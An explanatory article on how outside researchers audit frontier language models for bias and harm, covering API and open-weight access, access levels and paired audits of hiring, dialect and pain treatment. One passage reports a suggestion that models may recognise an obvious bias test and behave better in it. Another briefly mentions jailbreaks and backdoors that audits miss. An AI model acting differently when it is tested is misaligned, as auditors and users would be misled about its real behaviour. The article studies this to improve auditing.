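# Studying frontier AI models from outside: API access, open weights and independent audits of bias and harm

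## Who trains large models, who studies them, and through what access

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by calculating, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. The most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time are called frontier models, and companies train almost all of them. The people who study these models from outside are mostly academics. They either send text to a company's paid service and read the replies, or download a model that its developer has released and run it on their own machines. Each method permits some tests and rules out others. This difference matters a good deal in testing whether a model treats groups of people unequally or harms them, because the company that holds the best evidence also has a commercial interest in the answer.

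### From university laboratories to companies

Universities once trained most large models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) traces the change through 650 notable machine learning models, which were heavily cited, improved on the best existing results or had historical importance. It classes a model as large-scale if it was in the top quarter of models from its period by the amount of computation used in training. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022 industry-only teams accounted for around 81%. The split is sharpest for models that generate language or images. Of the 23 models released in 2022 with more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), industrial laboratories alone produced 16 and academic institutions alone produced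 one.

Money is the obvious reason academics train fewer large models than companies do. Besiroglu and colleagues add that large clusters of chips need specialist engineers, whom universities rarely employ, and that several leading AI companies run their own data centres. They also acknowledge that some academics have other interests, since small improvements to a well-explored technique are worth more to a company than to a scholar.

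The best source for the current share is the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI that draws on data from the research group Epoch AI. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models from 2025, or 91.6%. Five came from collaborations between companies and universities, two from other bodies and one from academia. The 91.6% is not directly comparable with the 81%, because the AI Index counts every notable model and the 81% covers only the quarter that took the most computation. The share also depends on how models are classified. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), Epoch AI counts a model as a collaboration only when at least 30% of its authors come from each side, so a paper by nine company researchers and one professor counts as industry.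 Even so, a single academic model in 2025 leaves little doubt that development has shifted toward industry.

Companies also disclose less than they used to. Stanford HAI reports that developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models, and did not disclose the parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of the largest recent models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The most common form of release was access through a company's servers, used for 45 of the 95 models.

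### What academics do with models they did not train

Academics now mostly evaluate, adapt or apply models that companies built. To adapt a model, they usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined 522,248 papers that cite at least one of 1,629 foundation models, which are large pretrained models that others can use for many purposes. They estimate that in 2024 about 1.1% of all scientific publications used a foundation model unmodified and 0.3% customised one.

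The models scientists adopt have not grown as fast as those the industry builds. In 2015 the average model scientists adopted was 5.4 times larger than the average model developers were building. By 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average adopted one. Trišović and colleagues also found that 78% of adopted models since 2019 were open for anyone to download, but that figure is weak evidence about language models, because 62% of the use they counted was of image-analysis models.

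Closed models, whose weights the company keeps private, are used much more in research on language. For *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) extracted every model that authors reported using in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. Among papers from 2023 onwards, 47.8% used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 53.6% used a downloadable model, and many used both. Of the papers that used one of these closed models, 95% used OpenAI's. The downloadable models were mostly small, with a median of 8 billion parameters. Researchers who study a model's internals therefore usually study a small model, while those who study the leading companies' flagship models do so through the companies' services.

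These counts measure use, and many of the papers will have used a model as a tool, for instance to label data, without studying the model itself. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, tried to separate the two kinds of work roughly by treating papers that rely on one family of models as mostly applied and papers that compare several as mostly research on AI. Across 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026, the share using downloadable models rose in both groups. In 2026, these models appeared in 44.0% of the single-family papers and 87.2% of the others. Dunivin does not interpret this as a conversion to open science. Half of the downloadable choices in single-family papers were Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and authors at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing a downloadable model.

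### One query, from prompt to answer

An application programming interface, or API, lets a program send text to a model on a company's computers and receive the output. *Create chat completion*, a page in OpenAI's manual for developers, gives a minimal example. The researcher's program sends a request to an address on OpenAI's servers. The request contains a key that identifies the paying customer, the name of a model (gpt-6.2-astra) and a message, or prompt, "Say hello in one sentence." Researchers call the address at which an API serves one named model an endpoint. Strictly, OpenAI has a single address for many models and the name in the request selects one of them, but the combination of address and model name is what matters for an audit.

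A model may receive a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's message. OpenAI describes these as instructions that the model should follow whatever the user writes. Researchers using the API can write a system prompt or leave it out, but in a chat interface, the website or app that ordinary users see, the company writes it. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, report that companies keep the system prompt hidden in the great majority of closed chat products.

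Software next splits all this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to the model. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, usually many billions of numbers set during training. The computer uses the tokens and weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. In the manual's example, the reply contains a one-line greeting, a token count for billing (19 in, 10 out) and the model's name. The company supplies that name, and nothing in the reply proves it is correct. The sample reply has a time stamp from March 2025, many months before the model it names existed, so OpenAI evidently updated the name and left the rest unchanged.

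Some APIs also return log probabilities on request. A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token, so it is zero for a certain token and more negative for less likely ones. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gives an example in which a model classifies newspaper headlines as technology, politics, sports or art. For a headline about a tennis champion making a debut with a symphony orchestra, the model answered "Art" with a log probability of −0.028, which is a probability of 97.2% (e^(−0.028) ≈ 0.972). "Sports" had −4.278, or 1.4%. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. A high log probability means that the model was very likely to write that answer, but the answer can still be wrong.

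Log probabilities save auditors a lot of work. Suppose a model has a 97% probability of recommending one job applicant and a 60% probability of recommending another. If an auditor asks about each applicant once, the model could well answer "yes" both times. An auditor with log probabilities sees the gap at once, while one who sees only text has to repeat each query many times and count the answers.

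The token the software picks also depends on a setting called temperature. The software usually raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1, the odds of "Art" against "Sports" in OpenAI's example are about 70 to 1. At T = 2 they fall to the square root of that, about 8 to 1, and at T = 0.5 they rise to about 4,900 to 1. Repeated answers therefore vary more at higher temperatures.

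Researchers are losing access to log probabilities and temperature settings on the newest closed models. OpenAI's manual still describes an option to see log probabilities for up to 20 alternative tokens at each position, but support depends on the model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned all 20, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew log probabilities from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and got log probabilities from only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%). The GPT-5.6 and Claude endpoints used for *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) did not accept a temperature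 setting.

### Open-weight and fully open models

A researcher who has a model's weights can run it without an API. Michaelov and colleagues call a model open-weight when its developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens), a description of the model's architecture and enough code to run it on any input. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are familiar examples. With such a model, a researcher can keep a fixed copy, set the temperature freely and read the probability of every possible token, but must also supply the hardware. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) notes that even a small model such as Qwen-8B takes about 8 gigabytes of memory just to load, and the largest open-weight models have many times as many parameters. This probably partly explains why academic work concentrates on small models.

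Researchers can learn little from open weights about where a model's behaviour came from. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* notes that many models marketed as open come without their training data or an account of how the developer selected it. Fully open models, which come with weights, training data and training code, are rare among the strongest systems. The best-known current ones are the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

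Whether the missing data matters depends on the research question. Michaelov and colleagues consider open weights sufficient for measuring what a model does or comparing it with another, but only sometimes sufficient for explaining its behaviour through its internal workings, because the explanation may lie in the data or the training code. A researcher with an open-weight model may therefore be able to measure a bias precisely but not trace it to the texts that produced it.

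### Levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) sort access to models into levels, borrowing the first terms from software testing. Black-box access lets a person only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log probabilities. White-box access covers everything inside the model: its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes) and its gradients, which measure how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output. It also allows fine-tuning.

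De facto white-box access falls between grey-box and white-box access. The auditor can indirectly run any procedure on the model but cannot copy the weights. Companies' greatest fear is that their weights will leak, so this level is meant to let outsiders run nearly all the tests without that risk.

Outside-the-box access is access to information about how a company built the model and how people use it, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests. It can come with any of the other levels of access or with none. A regulator who has company documents but cannot query the model has only outside-the-box access, while a student who has downloaded Llama has white-box access but knows little about the training data.

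The level of access to a model determines which tests researchers can run. An "attack" is a search for inputs, or for changes inside the model, that produce a faulty or harmful output.

| Access | What the auditor can reach | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Sets of test questions; attacks written by hand; attacks developed on another model and tried on this one; automated searches that need only outputs |
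| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal information | All black-box tests; with token probabilities, attacks guided by them |
| De facto white-box | Any procedure on the model, but no copy of the weights | All grey-box tests; gradient-based attacks; attacks on the activations; study of internal mechanisms; fine-tuning |
| White-box | The whole model | All of these, and copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documentation, internal test results | Review of methods, data and code; tests designed to complement the company's own |

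Services do not always fit one row. For example, some companies have sold fine-tuning through an API, which gives the customer one white-box test but not the others. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access alone is too little for a rigorous audit, but when they wrote, outside auditors had mostly had only black-box access to the leading closed models.

### Audits, benchmark scores and a company's own tests

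Casper and colleagues describe AI audits as structured evaluations that identify risks and improve transparency by assessing how well models and methods meet specific requirements. An audit differs from a benchmark score because it judges the model against a requirement. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. If a model scores 85%, the reader learns what share of the answers were right, but not whether 85% is good enough for screening job applications, or whether the errors fall mainly on one group of applicants. An auditor may use a benchmark as evidence, but has to say what standard the model should meet and whether it meets it.

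A company's own testers may use the same methods as an outside auditor, but the two arrangements differ in who chooses the questions and who decides what to publish. Casper and colleagues write that in early 2024 developers did most of the evaluation of closed and unreleased models in-house and disclosed methods and results selectively. Besiroglu and colleagues adopt a definition of third-party auditing in which an independent outsider evaluates a developer's claims about the safety, security, privacy and fairness of its system.

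Besiroglu and colleagues expect companies to examine their own systems more completely in one respect, since they can watch them at work among large numbers of users. Companies also have a reason to look for faults, because a model with fewer faults sells better. But this incentive is weaker because buyers understand the risks of AI poorly, and a company may not want to publish what it finds. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a critical paper on the risks of language models by Bender and colleagues (2021), after which Google reportedly dismissed one of its employees who had co-written it. Academics, especially those with tenure, can report faults more freely, but on the whole they have the least access. More access would not fix every weakness of outside audits. Casper and colleagues cite Raji and colleagues, who also found problems with the audits' scope, independence, professionalism and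 public disclosure.

### Bias and harm

In an audit, bias means a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes people that follows a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity and that the task does not justify. For example, a model is biased if it regularly scores otherwise identical résumés lower when the name suggests a particular ethnic group. New York City requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions.

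Harm is damage to someone's health, safety, money, privacy, reputation or opportunities. For example, someone who describes chest pain to a chatbot might read in the reply that they don't need a doctor, and delay treatment for a heart attack. Auditors also check whether models leak private information, produce false statements about real people or help with dangerous acts.

Bias and harm often occur together, but either can occur alone. The medical reply might be equally wrong for patients of every sex and ethnicity. The lower résumé score doesn't keep anyone from a job until an employer acts on it. Bias and harm also require different evidence. An auditor needs only an API key and a few thousand queries to measure the gap between the two résumés' scores. To show that real applicants lost work because of that gap, the auditor would have to know which employers use the model, what instructions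 they give it and what they do with the score.

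## How a bias audit through an API works, step by step

In a paired audit, researchers change only one feature, such as a name, between two otherwise identical inputs and compare the decisions. Economists used this method with résumés long before language models could read them. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some under names common among White Americans and some under names common among Black Americans. The résumés with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks.

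The method suits language models well because a model that receives two versions of a résumé in separate requests cannot compare them, whereas a recruiter would probably notice the same résumé under two names. It is also cheap. For *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) paid $14.68 for about 37,000 answers from commercial services.

### Building the pairs

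Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a paired hiring audit of 14 models. They started with 6,007 entry-level US job postings, sampled to match the mix of large firms in a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022). For each posting they generated four pairs of candidates. The candidates in each pair have the same education, work history, age and sex, and differ only in their first and last names, which were taken from lists used in field experiments. Removing postings with missing fields left 6,006 postings and 24,024 pairs.

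A system prompt tells the model to act as an HR hiring manager, decide whether the candidate should advance to a phone screen, and reply with only "yes" or "no". The user's message gives the firm, job title, location, posting date and one candidate's profile. It leaves out the job's duties and requirements, so the model has to infer them from the title.

Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the software always picks the most probable token. Their program looks for the first "yes" or "no" in the reply and discards any reply that has neither. They send each model 48,048 requests, one for each candidate. The 14 models come from eight developers and were released between May 2023 and April 2026.

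### The callback gap and McNemar's test

The callback gap is the share of White-coded candidates who get a "yes" minus the share of Black-coded candidates who do. In a paired audit this comes down to a simple count. Let N be the number of pairs and a the number in which both candidates get a "yes". Let b be the number in which only the White-coded candidate does, and c the number in which only the Black-coded candidate does. The two shares are (a + b)/N and (a + c)/N, and a cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

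callback gap = (b − c) / N

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model in the audit, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap is therefore 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-coded names. In the other 22,628 pairs, 94% of the total, both candidates got the same answer.

A gap could also arise by chance. McNemar's test asks how likely that is, and it uses only the pairs with different answers. If the names made no systematic difference, each of these pairs would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either candidate. With 1,396 tosses one would expect about 698 for each side, give or take 19 (one standard deviation). The actual count of 953 is more than 13 standard deviations away. The test expresses this as a single number, with a small correction because counts come in whole units:

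χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

If the names made no difference, a value above 3.84 would turn up only 5% of the time, and a value of 186 would practically never occur. A small audit would have missed the effect. With 240 pairs instead of 24,024, the same model would have produced a split of about 10 to 4 and a test statistic of 1.8, which is below 3.84.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but here four pairs share each posting. Gao and colleagues therefore also drew 2,000 random samples of whole postings, with replacement, and recalculated the gap for each. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points, so the shared postings do not explain the gap.

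### Later models and the human baseline

None of the 13 later models had a significant gap in favour of White-coded names. Nine had a significant gap in favour of Black-coded names, and the other four had no clear gap. Seven of the nine gaps remained significant after a correction for testing 14 models at once. The table shows half of the panel. A positive gap favours White-coded names, and the test statistics can be calculated from the counts.

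| Model | Release | "Yes" rate | Only White-coded candidate advances | Only Black-coded candidate advances | Gap (points) | McNemar χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 186 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 143 |
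| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 0.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 104 |

A gap near zero does not mean that a model ignored the names. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the differences ran in both directions and almost cancelled out. These differences may be random, or particular names may help or hurt for reasons unrelated to race, and the gap does not show which.

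Gao and colleagues repeated the audit for sex, using 13 of the models and 48,048 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other 12 models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap.

Gao and colleagues compare these gaps with those of human employers. They put the gap in the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, which covered about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, at 1.6 percentage points, and note that GPT-3.5-turbo's is larger. But the same gap in points is a larger relative difference when callback rates are low. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of 3.2 points with a callback rate of about 6.5%, so White-coded candidates got 50% more callbacks. GPT-3.5-turbo said "yes" to 91% of candidates, so a gap of 2.12 points raised the chances of White-coded candidates by only about 2%. The relative difference is larger for rejections, since the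 model rejected roughly 10% of Black-coded candidates and 8% of White-coded ones.

### One model from 2023

Gao and colleagues read the results as a reversal between generations of models. They suggest that developers' later training first pushed models from reproducing the bias in their data to favouring minority names, and then toward neutrality. One model from 2023 is weak evidence for this, especially as other audits of models from about that time found different results. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists an earlier audit by Tamkin and colleagues (2023) in which Claude 2.0 already favoured women and minorities. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and other models of that period on real résumés with the names swapped. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical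 man.

The later models' results do not follow release date either. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B within months of each other in 2024, yet the smaller one favoured Black-coded names by 3.01 points and the larger by an insignificant 0.16. Models from the same year can evidently differ as much as the supposed generations do.

The closed models in the panel are mostly small, cheap versions, such as GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An employer with thousands of applications might well choose one of these, but the results are weak evidence about the companies' strongest models. Gao and colleagues also switched off reasoning, the steps some models work through before answering, for GPT-5.4-mini. That may matter less than expected, because when Young and Matthews switched reasoning on in their audit of pain treatment, it changed how models treated patients in general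 more than it changed the differences between groups. Gao and colleagues do not explain why gpt-oss-120b said "yes" to 13% of candidates in the race audit but 45% in the gender audit, although the candidates were of the same kind.

The task also differs from real hiring. No employer could phone 91% of its applicants. Screening software like that at issue in a current lawsuit against the vendor Workday uses the requirements of the job, and a recruiter may see its output before anyone decides. A one-word answer at temperature zero also hides the model's probabilities, so two candidates who both get a "yes" count as treated equally even if "yes" was much more probable for one of them. The callback gap therefore shows an effect only when a candidate is close to the line between "yes" and "no".

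Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, provide some evidence that pass/fail questions lose information. They gave four models 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked for judgments in six formats. Numerical scores generally distinguished better from worse qualifications more reliably than pass/fail judgments did, so pass/fail judgments are presumably also worse at detecting small effects of a name. They found little or no bias by name, whether the names signalled race or, for Indian surnames, caste.

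### Names, labels and earlier conversations

A name is only one way for a model to learn who someone is. The user may state their race or sex, write in a dialect, or have a long history of conversations with the model. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether these cues are interchangeable. They took questions from people seeking medical, salary or legal advice, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss, and chose ones where race and sex should not affect the answer. They then added a cue to each question in one of four ways:

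- a line in the model's memory that gave the user's first name, such as Tyrone
- a line that stated the identity outright, such as "User is a Black male"
- earlier conversations that a real person from the group had held with a chatbot
- a translation of the whole question into African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak

This came to 14.8 million prompts for three models: GPT-5.2, Llama-3.1-8B and the fully open OLMo2-7B. Tonneau and colleagues compared the outcomes for Black and White users in each of the nine combinations of model and type of advice. In eight of the nine, at least two cues pointed in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An auditor who used only one cue would have contradicted most of the cues in 32.4% of the race comparisons and 22.6% of the gender comparisons.

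These figures exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Names and earlier conversations mostly produced outcomes close to parity, and with up to a million prompts for each set of names, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The result given by most cues is also only a reference point and may not be correct. Still, the cue clearly mattered more than the group. Changes from the answer without any cue had a correlation of about 0.98 between Black and White users under the same cue, but about 0.66 for the same group under different cues.

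Part of the explanation is that models often don't infer the user's group from the cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, with "unknown" as an option, it answered "Black" in 99.3% of cases where the prompt stated that the user was Black. That fell to between 8.6% and 35.6% with Black-coded names, depending on the list of names, and to under 2% with earlier conversations. A null result from a name audit is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may treat the groups equally or may not have connected the name with a group. Cues also carry other information, since names hint at social class and a change of dialect alters the grammar and reading level of the question. OLMo2-7B never inferred that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet its answers shifted more with dialect than those of the other two models.

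### Dialect

The best-known evidence on dialect bias predates most of the models in use today. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a technique from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. Without mentioning race, they gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the writer was like. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and its counterpart began "I am so happy".

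The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". By Hofmann and colleagues' measure, these associations were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical murder trials, sentenced them to death more often. When the prompt asked about African Americans by name, the descriptions were much more positive, so an audit that stated race openly would have missed the problem. The contrast between the two kinds of prompt was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human ratings of their answers. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that such training hides the prejudice without removing it.

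*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) gives a possible reason training has not fixed this. African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and the scoring models that developers use in training often give it lower scores.

Somewhat later models still have the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. Each pair expressed the same meaning in the two dialects. When the models rated the tweets one at a time, they gave the standard versions higher scores on positive traits and lower scores on negative ones, usually by a small or moderate margin. When both versions appeared in the same prompt, the differences generally grew,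 and in DeepSeek-V3 the average effect was about 50% larger.

Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, Kondapally and colleagues found that labeling the text did not make the models more careful. Stating which dialect a tweet was in widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model in side-by-side comparisons. The two results could both be right, because Kondapally's labels named a dialect and Hofmann's named a race.

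There is less evidence about newer models. GPT-5.2, the most recent model in these dialect tests, responded less to dialect than OLMo2-7B, for which the ratio of Black to White outcomes ranged from 0.92 to 1.08. But Tonneau and colleagues measured the model's advice, not its judgments of character, so we can't tell from their results whether the stereotypes are gone.

### Rating, ranking and choosing

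Kondapally and colleagues changed the result by showing two tweets together instead of one at a time, and other changes to the question can do the same. The models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested were more likely to hire women, but when asked what total pay to offer, most offered women less than men with the same résumé, though the gap averaged under 3 cents in the dollar across industries. The direction of the bias an auditor reported would therefore have depended on whether they asked about hiring or pay.

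Lukk tested whether such choices explain why earlier audits contradict each other. FairFund-Bench consists of 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, which 14 models judged in several ways. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, they slightly favoured minority claimants, by 0.09 points for Black-coded names, 0.06 for Hispanic and 0.05 for Asian. When they ranked several appeals together, Asian claimants fell 0.067 places behind White ones and Hispanic claimants 0.044 places, though the Hispanic result could be due to chance. Black claimants did no worse than White ones. The reversal for Asian claimants was small, equivalent to losing one place in every 15 rankings.

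In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and fixed their main test before collecting data. Each model rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. The three fields, four applicant groups and three formats gave 36 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, that many comparisons would produce about two false alarms, so Vohra and Ravikiran applied a stricter standard to the whole set. None of the 36 met it, and the reversal did not appear.

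A null result is informative only if the test could have detected an effect. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran added enough rankings to rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk found, but they could not rule it out in lending or triage. They still found a small advantage for Black-coded names in ratings, about half the size Lukk found, but it was not statistically significant after the correction. They also let models rank candidates as equal, unlike earlier audits that forced an order. When two applications are identical, a forced order can only reflect the name, the position in the list or chance, so forcing an order may explain some of the earlier reversal.

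Being at the top of the list raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places. On the same scale, this was about twice the largest effect of race or sex in the rankings, although the data don't firmly establish that it was larger. Roy and colleagues also found that the order of two résumés significantly changed which one a model picked. An auditor can balance out this effect by putting each group in each position equally often, as Lukk and Vohra and Ravikiran did, but an employer who pastes applications into a prompt in the order they arrived probably won't do this.

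Lukk also varied how obvious the test was. When appeals differed only in the claimants' names, nearly all the models divided $10,000 equally among them. When the appeals also described different situations, the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that models may recognise an obvious bias test and behave better in it. But Vohra and Ravikiran found that models also ranked applicants as equal every time they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so equal treatment of otherwise identical applications need not be a response to race. Lukk's figures are also averages of absolute differences, which random variation alone can raise, and answers vary more when the appeals do. Obvious tests could plausibly understate bias, but these experiments don't settle whether they do.

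### The wording of the job advert

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied the job advert, whereas most hiring audits vary the candidate. They wrote 20 pairs of adverts for the same jobs, with one version welcoming applicants from underrepresented backgrounds and the other asking for things like "seamless cultural fit". Six small open-weight models then scored from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to a White, Black, Asian American or Hispanic American candidate.

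Black candidates' average score fell by 2.20 points, from 8.45 under the welcoming wording to 6.25 under the exclusionary wording, while White candidates' fell by 1.00, from 7.16 to 6.16. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty on non-White candidates, but the scores seem to fit a different description. Black candidates lost a large advantage, and neither they nor the other two groups fell below White candidates. Mistral was an exception, scoring non-White candidates 1.27 points lower than White ones under the exclusionary wording.

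The results for gender are similar. Women scored an average of 6.72 and men 6.85 for adverts full of words like "competitive" and "decisive", while women scored 7.53 and men 7.11 for adverts that stressed cooperation. The wording clearly affected the scores, but the design probably inflated the effect. The prompts stated the candidate's race or sex outright and said that no other background was available, so the model had almost no other information about the candidate. With a full résumé in the prompt, it would also have evidence of the candidate's skills to weigh against the label.

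### The noise floor

All of these audits compare two answers and attribute the difference to whatever changed between the prompts. But models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. An auditor therefore needs to know the noise floor, which is how often the answer differs when the same prompt is sent again. If a new name changes 8% of answers and resending the original prompt also changes 8%, the name has had no visible effect. Gao and colleagues don't report a noise floor, so readers cannot tell how many of GPT-5.4-mini's 1,775 split pairs were due to the names.

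Young and Matthews audited 17 models for bias in pain treatment, testing them in 24 configurations, for example with reasoning on or off. Doctors in the United States have long given Black and Hispanic patients less pain relief than White patients, and a model could have learned the same pattern from medical texts. The researchers gave the models descriptions of patients in pain and had them rate the pain from 0 to 10 and choose a treatment. Each case appeared with eight identities, combining four ethnic groups with two sexes, and the prompt either stated the identity or signalled it through a name.

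In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the descriptions, and two of the four models copied that number every time. Copying would hide any bias in how a model assesses pain, so they removed the rating before the main test.

None of the 1,386 comparisons between a White man and another patient was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Six were significant under a looser correction that treated each configuration separately, and all six favoured Black patients. Using 50 cases that clinicians had written for an earlier study, Young and Matthews could rule out a difference in pain ratings of more than about a quarter of a point for every group in every configuration. The results for opioid decisions were less certain, and in the smaller of their two experiments they could not rule out a difference of 20 percentage points.

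The noise floor varied widely. One small model, ministral-3, changed its pain rating in 35% of cases when given the same prompt again with a different random seed (the number that sets the software's random choices). Across the larger experiment, changing the patient's identity typically altered the answer only half a percentage point more often than repeating the prompt did.

The answers varied far more between models than between patient groups. For the same White male patient, one configuration recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. The configurations also differed in prompt format and serving software, so the models may not account for the whole gap. But a hospital that checked only for differences between groups could find none and still have a model that recommends the high dose for almost every patient.

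## What outputs alone can and cannot prove

Most bias audits of closed models rely only on the models' answers, and researchers disagree about how much an auditor can conclude from them. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that it is the minimum every auditor should have and that many audits need little more. Companies have a stake in the answer. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

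### The objections to black-box audits

Casper and colleagues point out that auditors can test only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs. A typical vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts. Auditors therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and they tend to miss failures that ordinary test sets don't contain, such as jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (faults that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger).

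An auditor can estimate the average callback gap from a sample of résumés, just as a pollster can estimate public opinion from a sample of voters. The number of possible inputs matters much more when the auditor is looking for a specific fault that would be serious even if it were very rare.

A second objection is that an auditor cannot test the parts of a system separately. A company may filter both the prompts that reach the model and the answers it gives, so an auditor who receives a refusal can't tell which part of the system produced it. If a chatbot declines to rank job applicants by ethnicity only because of a filter, an employer who buys the same model without the filter might get the ranking.

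Casper and colleagues also point out that the choice of queries affects the result. Tonneau and colleagues' comparison of demographic cues is a clear example. A system can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. Access to the weights would only partly solve this, because an auditor would still have to decide which inputs to run.

It is also hard to explain a model's decisions from outside. Auditors change parts of the input and watch whether the output changes, but Casper and colleagues cite research in which such methods failed to identify the features that caused a decision. Asking the model for its reasons is not a good substitute, since the reasons language models give tend not to match how they reached the answer. Auditors therefore also struggle to recommend a repair. If all they have is a list of prompts with bad answers, the company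 can train the model on those prompts, but this may leave the cause in place.

### The case for black-box access as a minimum

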